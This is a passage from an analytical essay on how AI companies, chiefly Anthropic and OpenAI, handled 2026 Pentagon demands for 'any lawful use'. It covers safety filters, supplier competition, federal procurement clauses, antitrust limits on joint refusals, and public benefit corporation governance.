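The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that a contractual ban does little if the company never learns of a breach. Anthropic was in that position because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. A working filter can stop a forbidden request before anyone acts on the answer, without a lawsuit or a whistleblower. As Mulligan put it, usage policies "on their own, are not a guarantee of anything." Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff" because the Pentagon would always have some room to interpret the wording.

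This is an advantage, although neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published evidence of how well the filters work on a classified network. The filters should catch an explicit request to track American protesters, but they will be less reliable when a forbidden request looks like ordinary data analysis.

Supporters can also argue that OpenAI has more influence as a supplier than it would as a critic. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems* reports that Altman told staff he hoped the best models would keep the government working with OpenAI even if its safety systems annoyed officials, and that he expected xAI to do whatever the Pentagon asked. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts provided for this kind of influence. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast the risks of their own models and take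 part in simulated crises with officials.

The March amendments are the clearest example of influence, because Altman could reopen the terms by approaching Michael once. Access alone does not explain the result, however, because there was also a public backlash, and some users were leaving ChatGPT for Claude. Anthropic had agreed to the same advisory work in 2025, but this did not protect it when it refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. Such influence probably works best on details the Pentagon doesn't mind conceding.

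Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to the advisory role itself. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and that independent assessments would serve the public better.

### How little the contract adds to the law

Apart from the March wording on surveillance, every published limit repeats a rule that already applied to the Pentagon, which is what Gao meant by window dressing. The contract's weapons clause would lose most of its force if the Pentagon rewrote Directive 3000.09 to require less human control, whereas Anthropic's ban would have remained in place.

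The technical safeguards last only as long as OpenAI wants to keep them. A company with full discretion over its filters can relax them under pressure, and on a classified network the public might never find out. By contrast, when Google deleted its weapons pledge from a public website, reporters noticed within a day. A contractual ban is harder to weaken quietly, because the company and the Pentagon both have to agree to a change in writing.

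Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's claims about the contract. The company says government rules prevent it from publishing the full text because the contract covers a classified system. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific language, a spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier statements. The Intercept summarized his pitch as "Trust me". Bullock pointed out that nobody can judge how firm the limits are from a small excerpt, since a clause elsewhere could weaken or strengthen them.

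It makes sense to keep parts of the contract secret, because a description of the filters could help someone evade them. But OpenAI could have let lawyers with security clearances read all of it and publish a general opinion, much as its employees proposed.

As critics say, OpenAI's contract adds almost nothing to existing policy on autonomous weapons. The main barrier to using its models in such weapons is that they run in the cloud. OpenAI has a better case on domestic surveillance. Since March, the contract has prohibited some surveillance that the law allows, and OpenAI's filters give it a chance of noticing violations, which Anthropic did not have.

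### Later developments in 2026

On May 1 the Pentagon listed OpenAI among the companies that would supply AI to its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026). OpenAI had promised to keep updating its classifiers, but it is unclear whether President Trump's June memorandum now requires the company to get permission before adding a stricter one.

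The contract papers that The Intercept obtained in September through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit raised more doubts about the filters. One version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that OpenAI and the government had both signed a separate document on February 6 indicating that they agreed to a contract version with that number.

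OpenAI denied accepting the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft and removed it when the company objected. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the signed version included the clause, then told reporters hours later to disregard that confirmation. A Pentagon official suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the actual contract.

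OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since agencies sometimes release the wrong file, but the lawyer reversed position only after reporters contacted the company. Even if the clause never took effect, the Pentagon had wanted a model that seldom refused, only weeks before it accepted OpenAI's control over the safety stack. The February 27 amendment may have replaced whatever the two sides agreed on February 6, but outsiders can't confirm this because the oversight section is blacked out.

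Evans also said that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines, and that the signed agreement reflects those restrictions. He listed a ban on directing autonomous weapons among them, but did not mention that the published clause applies only where existing rules require human control.

OpenAI has since taken on more military work. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reports that the company helped NATO personnel build and deploy AI agents in a November exercise and gave the alliance access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI.

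## How competition between suppliers shaped the decisions

Hegseth could threaten to drop Claude because other companies were ready to sell to the Pentagon. On February 23, 2026, the day before he gave Anthropic its ultimatum, a defense official confirmed that Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to put its Grok model on classified systems, where Claude had until then been the only model. By the evening of May 1, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic.

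### Who accepted "any lawful use", and when

xAI had been a Pentagon supplier since July 2025, when it won a contract worth up to $200 million alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025)). For classified work it accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic had rejected, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The company did not respond to Axios' request for comment, but the commercial attraction is easy to see. It was entering a market where its only competitor was quarreling with the customer.

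Defense officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether Grok could do it alone. They sped up talks with Google and OpenAI and insisted that both accept the same standard. One source told Axios that OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal", and the New York Times reported that Google was closer. OpenAI reached an agreement four days later, and Google took another two months.

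| Company | Date in 2026 | Reported terms for classified work |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | By February 23 | "All lawful use" |
| OpenAI | February 27 | All lawful purposes, with some contractual limits and filters that OpenAI controls |
| Google | April 27 | "Any lawful government purpose", with no veto for Google |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection, Oracle | May 1 | "Lawful operational use" |

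The May agreements also covered the three earlier suppliers. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that the agreements let the Pentagon use OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools in both everyday operations and military scenarios. According to a Bloomberg report summarized in Redmondmag's *Pentagon Expands AI Deals With Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and Others* (2026), the new terms could give the Pentagon more freedom to use AI in secret combat-related work.

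Only some of the Pentagon's eight suppliers offered a replacement for Claude. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* reports that the Pentagon would get models from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, while Amazon and Microsoft would mainly provide infrastructure. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, had not yet publicly released a model. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were still finalizing details. The wording "lawful operational use" comes from a press release, so the contracts may contain exceptions or conditions that the public hasn't seen.

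The order in which the companies signed may have affected their terms. OpenAI negotiated when the Pentagon was about to lose its main supplier, and OpenAI kept control of its filters. By the time Google signed, the Pentagon had two alternatives, and Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters on request. Each new supplier should weaken the bargaining position of the next. But Google may have asked for less, and it had other business with the government to protect.

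### The federal procurement clause

GSA, the government's purchasing agency, nearly extended the Pentagon's principle to the civilian agencies that buy AI through it. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, included an irrevocable license for any lawful use and banned refusals based on a supplier's own policies.

The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the ban on refusals would mainly have affected the filters and policies around a model. A company might also have trained its next model with the clause in mind. The draft also allowed an agency and a supplier to revise the license in an individual order, so a company might have kept a restriction if an agency badly wanted its model.

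When an agency negotiates with each company separately, the first to accept its terms may take business from the others. If a standard clause requires every supplier to accept the same terms, no company gains that advantage, but one that refuses may lose many customers at once.

In June, GSA removed the broad license and the ban on refusals. Pullin and colleagues note that it also removed the option to revise terms in individual orders, so any adjustment now needed a contracting officer's written permission. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to parts of the revised text, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

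The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and contracting officers can add it to existing ones. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which lets the agency apply a new policy before formal rulemaking. The clause will stay in force until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a permanent regulation, which will involve another round of public comment. According to Will, GSA has not announced dates for that process.

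Reactions to the final text suggest that GSA did not restore the broad license. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that had criticized the drafts, said the "really scaled-back version" would do significantly less harm (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). He thought an official could still "force the hand of a vendor", because the clause requires suppliers to make reasonable efforts toward "objectivity", which an administration could interpret broadly. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

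### A simple model of the decision

A company facing a government's demand has to weigh the contract against several other things. It refuses when

**r + c > V + s**

In this inequality, *r* is what the company gains with customers and staff by refusing, *c* is what accepting would cost it, *V* is the contract's value, and *s* is the penalty it expects for refusing. The cost *c* can include legal risk, and it also includes whatever the company's leaders would give up to avoid helping with a use they think is wrong. The penalty *s* is weighted by its likelihood, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $3 billion counts as $300 million.

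The company refuses if the value of refusing, *r* minus *s*, is greater than the value of accepting, *V* minus *c*.

Suppose that *r* is 150, *c* is 200 and *V* is 100, all in millions of dollars. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. With no penalty, the company refuses, because accepting would cost it 350 and refusing only 100. With an expected penalty of 300, refusing would cost 400, so the company accepts. Its decision changes once the expected penalty passes 250, even though the contract and its leaders' opinions stay the same.

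Threats can therefore be a cheap way for a government to get what it wants. To win this company over with money alone, the government would have to raise the contract's value from 100 to over 350, whereas a threat of 300 costs it very little if the company gives in.

Anthropic's actual figures also suggest that the contract's value mattered least. Its maximum value over two years was a little over 1 percent of the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone, so even a small change in the company's other business would outweigh it.

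### Why substitutes matter to some leaders more than others

If a competitor will supply the same thing, a company's refusal may not prevent any harm. How much this matters depends on why the company's leaders object.

An executive who cares only about outcomes might be willing to give up $200 million to prevent a certain use. If there is a 90 percent chance that a competitor will supply an equally good model, refusing has only a 10 percent chance of preventing the use, so the executive should count *c* as 20 rather than 200. With no penalty, the company still refuses, by 170 to 100, because refusing gains it customers and staff. But an expected penalty of just over 70 is now enough to make it accept.

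Another executive might object to taking part. A doctor who refuses to assist at an execution does not become more willing on learning that the prison will find someone else. For this executive, *c* stays at 200 whatever competitors do, and the company refuses until the penalty passes 250. When the penalty is between 70 and 250, the two executives make opposite decisions even though they agree on all the facts.

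An executive who judges a decision by its outcome still has reasons to refuse, even if a competitor would supply the government instead. The competitor's product may be worse or take months to install. A public refusal can also improve the terms that competitors get. OpenAI added its ban on surveillance with purchased data only after the dispute had drawn attention to the problem. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the government's terms in February, OpenAI might have faced less pressure to ask for the ban.

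On the other hand, such an executive might think that accepting would do good. If xAI would do whatever the Pentagon asked, as Sam Altman expected, a supplier with working filters might prevent some misuse by taking business that would otherwise go to xAI. This works only if the Pentagon sends its sensitive requests to the more careful supplier. If one model refuses a request, an agency with access to several can send it to another, so a single permissive supplier may be enough to defeat everyone else's restrictions.

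Substitutes also affect the penalty for refusing. A government can't easily exclude a company whose product it needs, so each additional supplier makes a threat to exclude one more believable. But a company that refuses alone may also gain more customers, because people who dislike the government's terms have only one supplier to choose.

Amodei acted more like someone who objected to taking part than someone trying to deny the Pentagon a capability. He offered to help the military move to another supplier, which would make little sense if he mainly wanted to keep AI out of the two forbidden uses. But he also accepted that the Pentagon was entitled to choose its suppliers, and he may have hoped that his refusal would influence other companies or Congress. His objection to autonomous weapons was also partly about outcomes, since he thought current models were too unreliable.

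### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Within hours, the Pentagon found another company to sign, but it took about six months to replace the software. In the meantime, American forces reportedly relied on Claude in the war with Iran.

Officials had therefore been right that replacing Claude would be difficult. An executive who judges by outcomes could cite those months as evidence that refusing has some effect when a model is deeply embedded in a customer's work. But the Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared the alternatives, so it did not have to go without a model. Anthropic's refusal greatly inconvenienced the Pentagon but probably did little to limit what it could eventually do with AI.

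Microsoft's cutoff of the Israeli surveillance unit probably had a similarly limited effect, because Amazon was available as a substitute.

### How customers and staff reacted

Anthropic's refusal attracted consumers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps the weekend after, and some ChatGPT users switched to it. Downloads are weak evidence of a lasting gain, though, because a free app costs nothing to try and many people who install one never pay for it.

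Cancelled subscriptions matter more, but it takes many of them to equal the revenue from a defense contract. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic. At $20 a month, a common price for a basic subscription, the company would need about 417,000 additional subscribers for a year to match that. That is a lot of people to gain from one decision, but it is plausible for a product with a mass audience.

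Business customers had more reason to be nervous, and some questioned Anthropic or dropped Claude after the government acted. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) also describes frozen partnerships and disrupted work. These companies feared losing their own government work and had no evident objection to Anthropic's principles. In the inequality, their departures count toward *s*, the penalty, even though the loss came from private customers.

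Civilian agencies kept buying from Anthropic. GSA had suspended Claude on its government-wide platform in February, but in October it signed an expanded agreement that gives federal agencies 40 percent off usage with no minimum purchase. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, describes the company's relations with officials outside the Pentagon as apparently solid. Judge Lin's injunction helped make the agreement possible. Her ruling reduced the penalty only after Anthropic had taken the risk, and a company deciding in advance could not count on such a ruling.

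The prices also suggest that AI companies value government business for more than its immediate revenue. Anthropic's previous offer to agencies was $1 per user, and Google was charging $0.47 per agency for Gemini. Nobody expects to profit at those prices, so the companies presumably hope that agencies will come to depend on their models and pay more later. If so, a company that refuses a contract loses future business as well.

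Employees had less effect than customers did. Some people resigned from OpenAI and Google over the companies' Pentagon agreements, but both companies kept the agreements. Neither appears to have lost enough people to outweigh the benefits of a good relationship with the government. A refusal may still help a company recruit researchers who care about usage restrictions, but that effect would be harder to observe than a resignation.

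### What AI firms said about selling to the Pentagon

Evidence that AI companies wanted the Pentagon's business predates the dispute. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) examines why some AI firms sold to the Pentagon and others stayed away. Bowne, a lawyer serving in the US military, surveyed business decision-makers at firms that differed in size, maturity, location and experience with defense work, then interviewed some of them to understand their answers.

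Bowne found that AI firms considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They preferred contracts that they could negotiate, that were awarded quickly, and that let them change the product as work progressed. Fixed requirements and unfamiliar regulations deterred them. Bowne also asked whether they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, whether they were comfortable with lethal uses of their technology, and whether defense work might harm their image. But he concluded that contract law and procurement practice were among the most significant obstacles.

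These findings help explain why so many suppliers were willing to replace Anthropic. They also suggest that Hegseth's approach had a drawback, since a uniform term on lawful use is the kind of fixed requirement that firms disliked. However, the term does not seem to have kept the biggest suppliers away.

The thesis predates both the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with the leading AI companies and the dispute. A firm that sells image recognition to the Air Force faces different choices from one whose general-purpose model could be used in almost any military program. The Pentagon also did not threaten Bowne's participants with exclusion from the market, so his study is better evidence of the value of a contract than of how companies respond to penalties.

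### Attempts to act together

Each company might have found it easier to refuse the Pentagon if the others had refused too. Before Hegseth's deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint open letter asking their leaders to keep to the same two limits as Anthropic. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in.

The employees had identified a real problem, but recognizing it does not solve it. If every company refuses, none of them stands out to customers, so *r* falls. The contract also becomes more valuable to any company that accepts while the others refuse, because it would be the Pentagon's only supplier. If *r* falls to 50 and *V* rises to 300 in the earlier example, the company accepts even without a penalty, by 300 to 250. In any case, xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms, so only the other three could have refused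 together.

Anthropic got more support in court. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting it, and Microsoft filed its own. Two months later, Microsoft signed an agreement for "lawful operational use". Those positions are compatible, since a company can accept the Pentagon's terms and still want protection if it refuses a future demand.

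Four technology trade associations took a similar approach in briefs to both courts. In the D.C. Circuit, they argued that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over contract terms into a security finding and skipped the procedures Congress required. They warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. In terms of the inequality, they argued that a larger *s* eventually makes companies reluctant to sell at all, because any contract might lead to a dispute.

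The associations based their case on procurement law, fair procedure and free speech, and did not ask the judges to endorse limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. This made it easier for competitors with different policies to support Anthropic, but it meant that winning would protect a company's right to refuse without making any other company more likely to refuse.

The briefs had some influence in California, where Lin cited the associations' arguments when she granted the preliminary injunction, but they did not persuade the D.C. Circuit majority. Matt Schruers, who heads one of the four associations, said the September ruling "should alarm any government contractor" (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*).

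### Antitrust limits on a joint refusal

American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on which terms they will refuse. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had promised one another not to sell to the Pentagon without the two restrictions, the government could have called the agreement a group boycott.

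Good motives might not have protected the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, DC, had jointly stopped taking new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would improve their clients' defense, but the Court ruled that the boycott was illegal.

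AI companies could argue that their case is different because they would be seeking limits on use rather than more money. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi that aimed to secure equal rights. But those boycotters were customers seeking political change, while the AI companies would be competing sellers agreeing on their own contract terms. A court might examine the effects of such an agreement instead of condemning it automatically, but few general counsels would want to rely on that.

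The companies would also have been refusing the government that enforces antitrust law. The Justice Department could investigate them, and the United States can sue for triple damages when an antitrust violation injures it as a buyer. The Defense Production Act offers some protection for voluntary agreements between companies, but only if the government sponsors them, and an administration that wanted the restrictions gone would have no reason to sponsor one.

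Each company can still refuse on its own and publicly explain why, even if it knows that competitors are likely to do the same, as long as they have not agreed to refuse together. Altman stayed within these limits when he asked the Pentagon to offer every company the terms OpenAI had received.

Competitors may also lobby the government and support a court case together, because antitrust law generally does not apply to genuine attempts to influence official decisions. Companies and trade groups had this protection when they objected to GSA's broad license, and no supplier had to refuse a contract to get the license dropped.

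## What public benefit structures required and what they did

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, and at each company a body with a public mission has the power to choose most or all of the directors. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI accepted them on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. The law and the companies' own rules allowed their leaders to make either choice.

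### What Delaware law asks of directors

Delaware added the public benefit corporation to its corporate code in 2013. Under section 362, such a company must name at least one public benefit in its charter. It must then balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's named benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

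Section 365 requires the board to do this balancing, but the duty is easy to meet. A director satisfies it by making a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The statute doesn't weight or rank the three interests, which leaves the board considerable freedom. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the form as allowing a board to pursue all three at once.

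Anthropic's directors could have concluded that keeping Claude out of mass surveillance was good for humanity and worth losing a $200 million agreement, or that democratic armies need the best models and Anthropic would do more good by working with the Pentagon than by refusing to. A court would probably have accepted either decision.

The statute also requires the company to report to its stockholders, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

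### Who can enforce the duty

Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and under section 367 the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

This makes a large difference for Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, when it was still private, so plaintiffs would have needed a stake worth about $19 billion to sue. Anthropic closed its public offering on November 20 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a small fund or a wealthy individual can afford.

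A shareholder could sue the directors for giving up too much profit or for neglecting the public purpose. In either case, the shareholder would have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would approve their decision.

The people the company is supposed to benefit can't sue under these provisions, because under Section 365 directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. If an agency used Claude to combine the phone and bank records of a nurse in Chicago, she might have a claim against the agency, but she could not sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance her interests. Delaware had a practical reason for this rule. If every beneficiary could sue, Anthropic's directors would face about eight billion potential plaintiffs, since the company's stated beneficiary is humanity.

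### What an ordinary board could have done

The directors of an ordinary company could probably have refused the Pentagon too. The business judgment rule would have protected them, and courts applying it accept quite indirect business reasons.

In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs sued because the team would not install lights for night games, which could have sold more tickets. The shareholder said that the majority owner, Philip Wrigley, thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about how night games would affect the neighborhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case. It reasoned that a decline in the neighborhood might also hurt the team in the long run.

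An ordinary AI company could offer better reasons than Wrigley's. Customers might stop trusting it, researchers might leave, and it might be blamed for a weapon that killed the wrong people. Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit without any public benefit clause in its charter, and Google was also an ordinary corporation when it let its Maven contract lapse.

The public benefit form matters more when directors openly accept lower profits to pursue another goal. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a measure that the controlling owners of Craigslist, the classified ads site, meant to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. He held that directors of a for-profit corporation could not defend a policy that admittedly aimed not to maximize its value for stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation can openly give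 such a reason.

Dario Amodei had two objections to the Pentagon's terms. His doubts about autonomous weapons needed little protection from the public benefit statute, since any software maker could refuse to sell its product for a task it might fail at. His other objection, to mass surveillance, was about people's rights under outdated laws. An ordinary board could have defended that too by citing its customers' trust, but the statute let Anthropic give its actual reason.

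The public benefit form also helps a company keep its usage restrictions if someone tries to buy it. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must generally seek the best price for its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could turn down a higher bid from a defense contractor that planned to drop the restrictions.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

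Public benefit status leaves directors to balance competing interests, so it matters who chooses them. Anthropic explained how its directors are chosen in the October 2026 prospectus for its share offering. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 17, and the final version kept the main terms on control.

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
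| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but no more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's charitable fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
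| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

Shareholders decide most matters by general vote, including the election of three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four through its Class T share, which otherwise has no part in the general vote. The trust's power is therefore not part of the total used to calculate the founders' 50.1 percent.

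Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the company's seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. By his figures, they own roughly a tenth of the company together, but the single Class F share gives them a majority of the general vote, which new stock cannot dilute. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders at the company for 90 days.

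Public investors therefore have little say. Anthropic warned them in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Amazon and Google have even less formal power. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon holds 14.6 percent of the stock after the offering and Google holds 13.4 percent, but none of their shares carry ordinary votes.

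### The trustees and directors

The trust has five seats, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Four of them had occupants when the company filed its prospectus:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine, a former adviser to Senator John McCain, heads a think tank on defense and foreign policy, the Center for a New American Security.
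- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in mid-2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who is a member of a group that advises the government on defense science, joined in October 2026.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, but must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Under Nasdaq's rules, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", so this committee does not have to be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is Dario Amodei's sister and chairs the board. Management therefore learns who may become a trustee before the appointment, but has no known power to block it.

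*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum by a pseudonymous writer who had read the company's charter, lists the directors as of October 2026. The trust's directors on Anthropic's board were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, an official in the first Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was vacant. The common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the preferred shareholders had chosen Yasmin Razavi.

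Two of the trust's directors joined during the dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment in February, while Amodei was still exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, and Narasimhan's on April 14, after the company had sued. Liddell's contacts could help a company in trouble with a Trump administration, but Anthropic could also use his experience as finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. No public evidence connects his appointment with the dispute.

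The trust's appointees lacked a board majority for much of the dispute, including when Amodei refused. The trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February, according to Zinner, but Narasimhan appears to have been the fourth to take a seat. Before that, the trust had at most three directors on a board of six. It had four of seven from mid-April until Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May. The trust had not replaced him by early October.

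### Who could reverse a refusal

If the Pentagon offered Anthropic the same terms in 2027 and Amodei refused again, he could reverse that decision without a vote. If he didn't, the board could overrule or replace him.

With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors had a majority and could order the company to sign even if both Amodeis and the third director elected by the general vote objected. With one of the trust's seats empty, the board might split three to three. Under the charter in force in October 2026, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have upheld his own refusal to sign. Because of that exception, he presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal.

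If the trust's directors supported Amodei, the trustees could replace them with people willing to sign. The trustees choose one another by majority vote, so if the same rule applies to directors, three of the four current trustees would be enough. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four board seats has an additional approval requirement, which could delay or prevent a complete replacement.

The founders could not reverse the refusal through the general vote alone. Four of the seven could direct the Class F share and fill three board seats, but three directors could not outvote the trust's four. The founders could also pass a shareholder proposal asking the company to sign, but it would normally be only advisory because the board runs the business under Delaware law.

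Public investors could vote unanimously for the contract and still lose to the Class F share. If the founders deadlocked, the investors' votes would decide who filled those three seats, but the trust would still control the majority. Amazon and Google could only argue or use whatever rights their commercial contracts give them.

The voting arithmetic was different in February 2026, when six directors appear to have held seats. Overruling the refusal would have taken four votes. If both Amodeis had opposed overruling it, the other four directors (Hastings, Kreps, Liddell and Razavi) would all have had to vote in favor. Investors had chosen only one of those four, so an investor who wanted the Pentagon's money would have needed the support of all three directors the trust had chosen.

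### How shareholders can overrule the trust

When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained control of more board seats. Some observers worried that an investor could buy enough shares to reach the threshold, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell after the price rose. Amazon's and Google's large holdings made that worry more concrete, although outsiders couldn't tell how many of those shares had voting rights.

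The new share classes largely remove this danger by moving power to people inside the company. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes, and nobody can buy the founders' majority on the stock exchange. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees, voting their Class F and Class E shares together, can overrule the trust. They could do so even if every public investor supported the trustees.

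Such a vote would be a drastic way to settle a dispute over one contract. The founders and staff could use it to defend a restriction if trustees kept appointing directors who wanted to drop it, but they could also use it to remove a restriction that only the trust wanted to keep. Whether the vote protects the company's purpose therefore depends on which side is departing from that purpose.

The charter can't guarantee that the Class T share will last. The company wrote in the prospectus that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions even if someone who did not support the mission acquired the share. That is a weak safeguard, since new directors could strike a very different balance and still comply.

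### OpenAI's Foundation and safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Foundation holds a 26 percent stake and can appoint and remove every director of the company.

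The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change because OpenAI had started as a charity, and states supervise charitable assets. OpenAI made commitments to both, and agreed with California that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that met the company's own safety thresholds. It also agreed that on safety and security questions, the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

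On these questions, OpenAI's directors therefore have a stricter duty than Anthropic's, who may always take profit into account. Only shareholders can enforce Anthropic's balancing duty, whereas an attorney general could act against OpenAI if it broke its commitments.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to military contracts. The committee's most explicit power is over the release of models, while the Pentagon's agreement was mostly about what one customer could do with models OpenAI had already built. Directors could treat mass surveillance as a safety question or as a matter of public policy. The committee could at least claim a role in the filters OpenAI promised to run on classified networks, since these are safety measures. Neither OpenAI nor the two states has published a decision on this.

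The Foundation's independence is another difficulty, because many of its directors also serve on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation in September 2026, seven months after the Pentagon agreement. He attends the company's board meetings but has no vote.

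Aprill thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier plans, which would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants. She also warned that outsiders can rarely tell how well such a company is governed, because it has to disclose so little.

### xAI gives up its public benefit status

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, which is similar to Delaware's. By May 2024 the company had dropped that status without announcing the change. It had been an ordinary corporation for at least 21 months when it accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard in February 2026.

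The change came too early to be a response to the Pentagon's demand. It matters because it shows how easily a company can give up public benefit status when the person who controls it no longer wants it. Delaware also made this simpler in 2020. A public benefit corporation there can now generally convert into an ordinary one with the approval of its board and a majority of the voting shares, unless its charter requires more.

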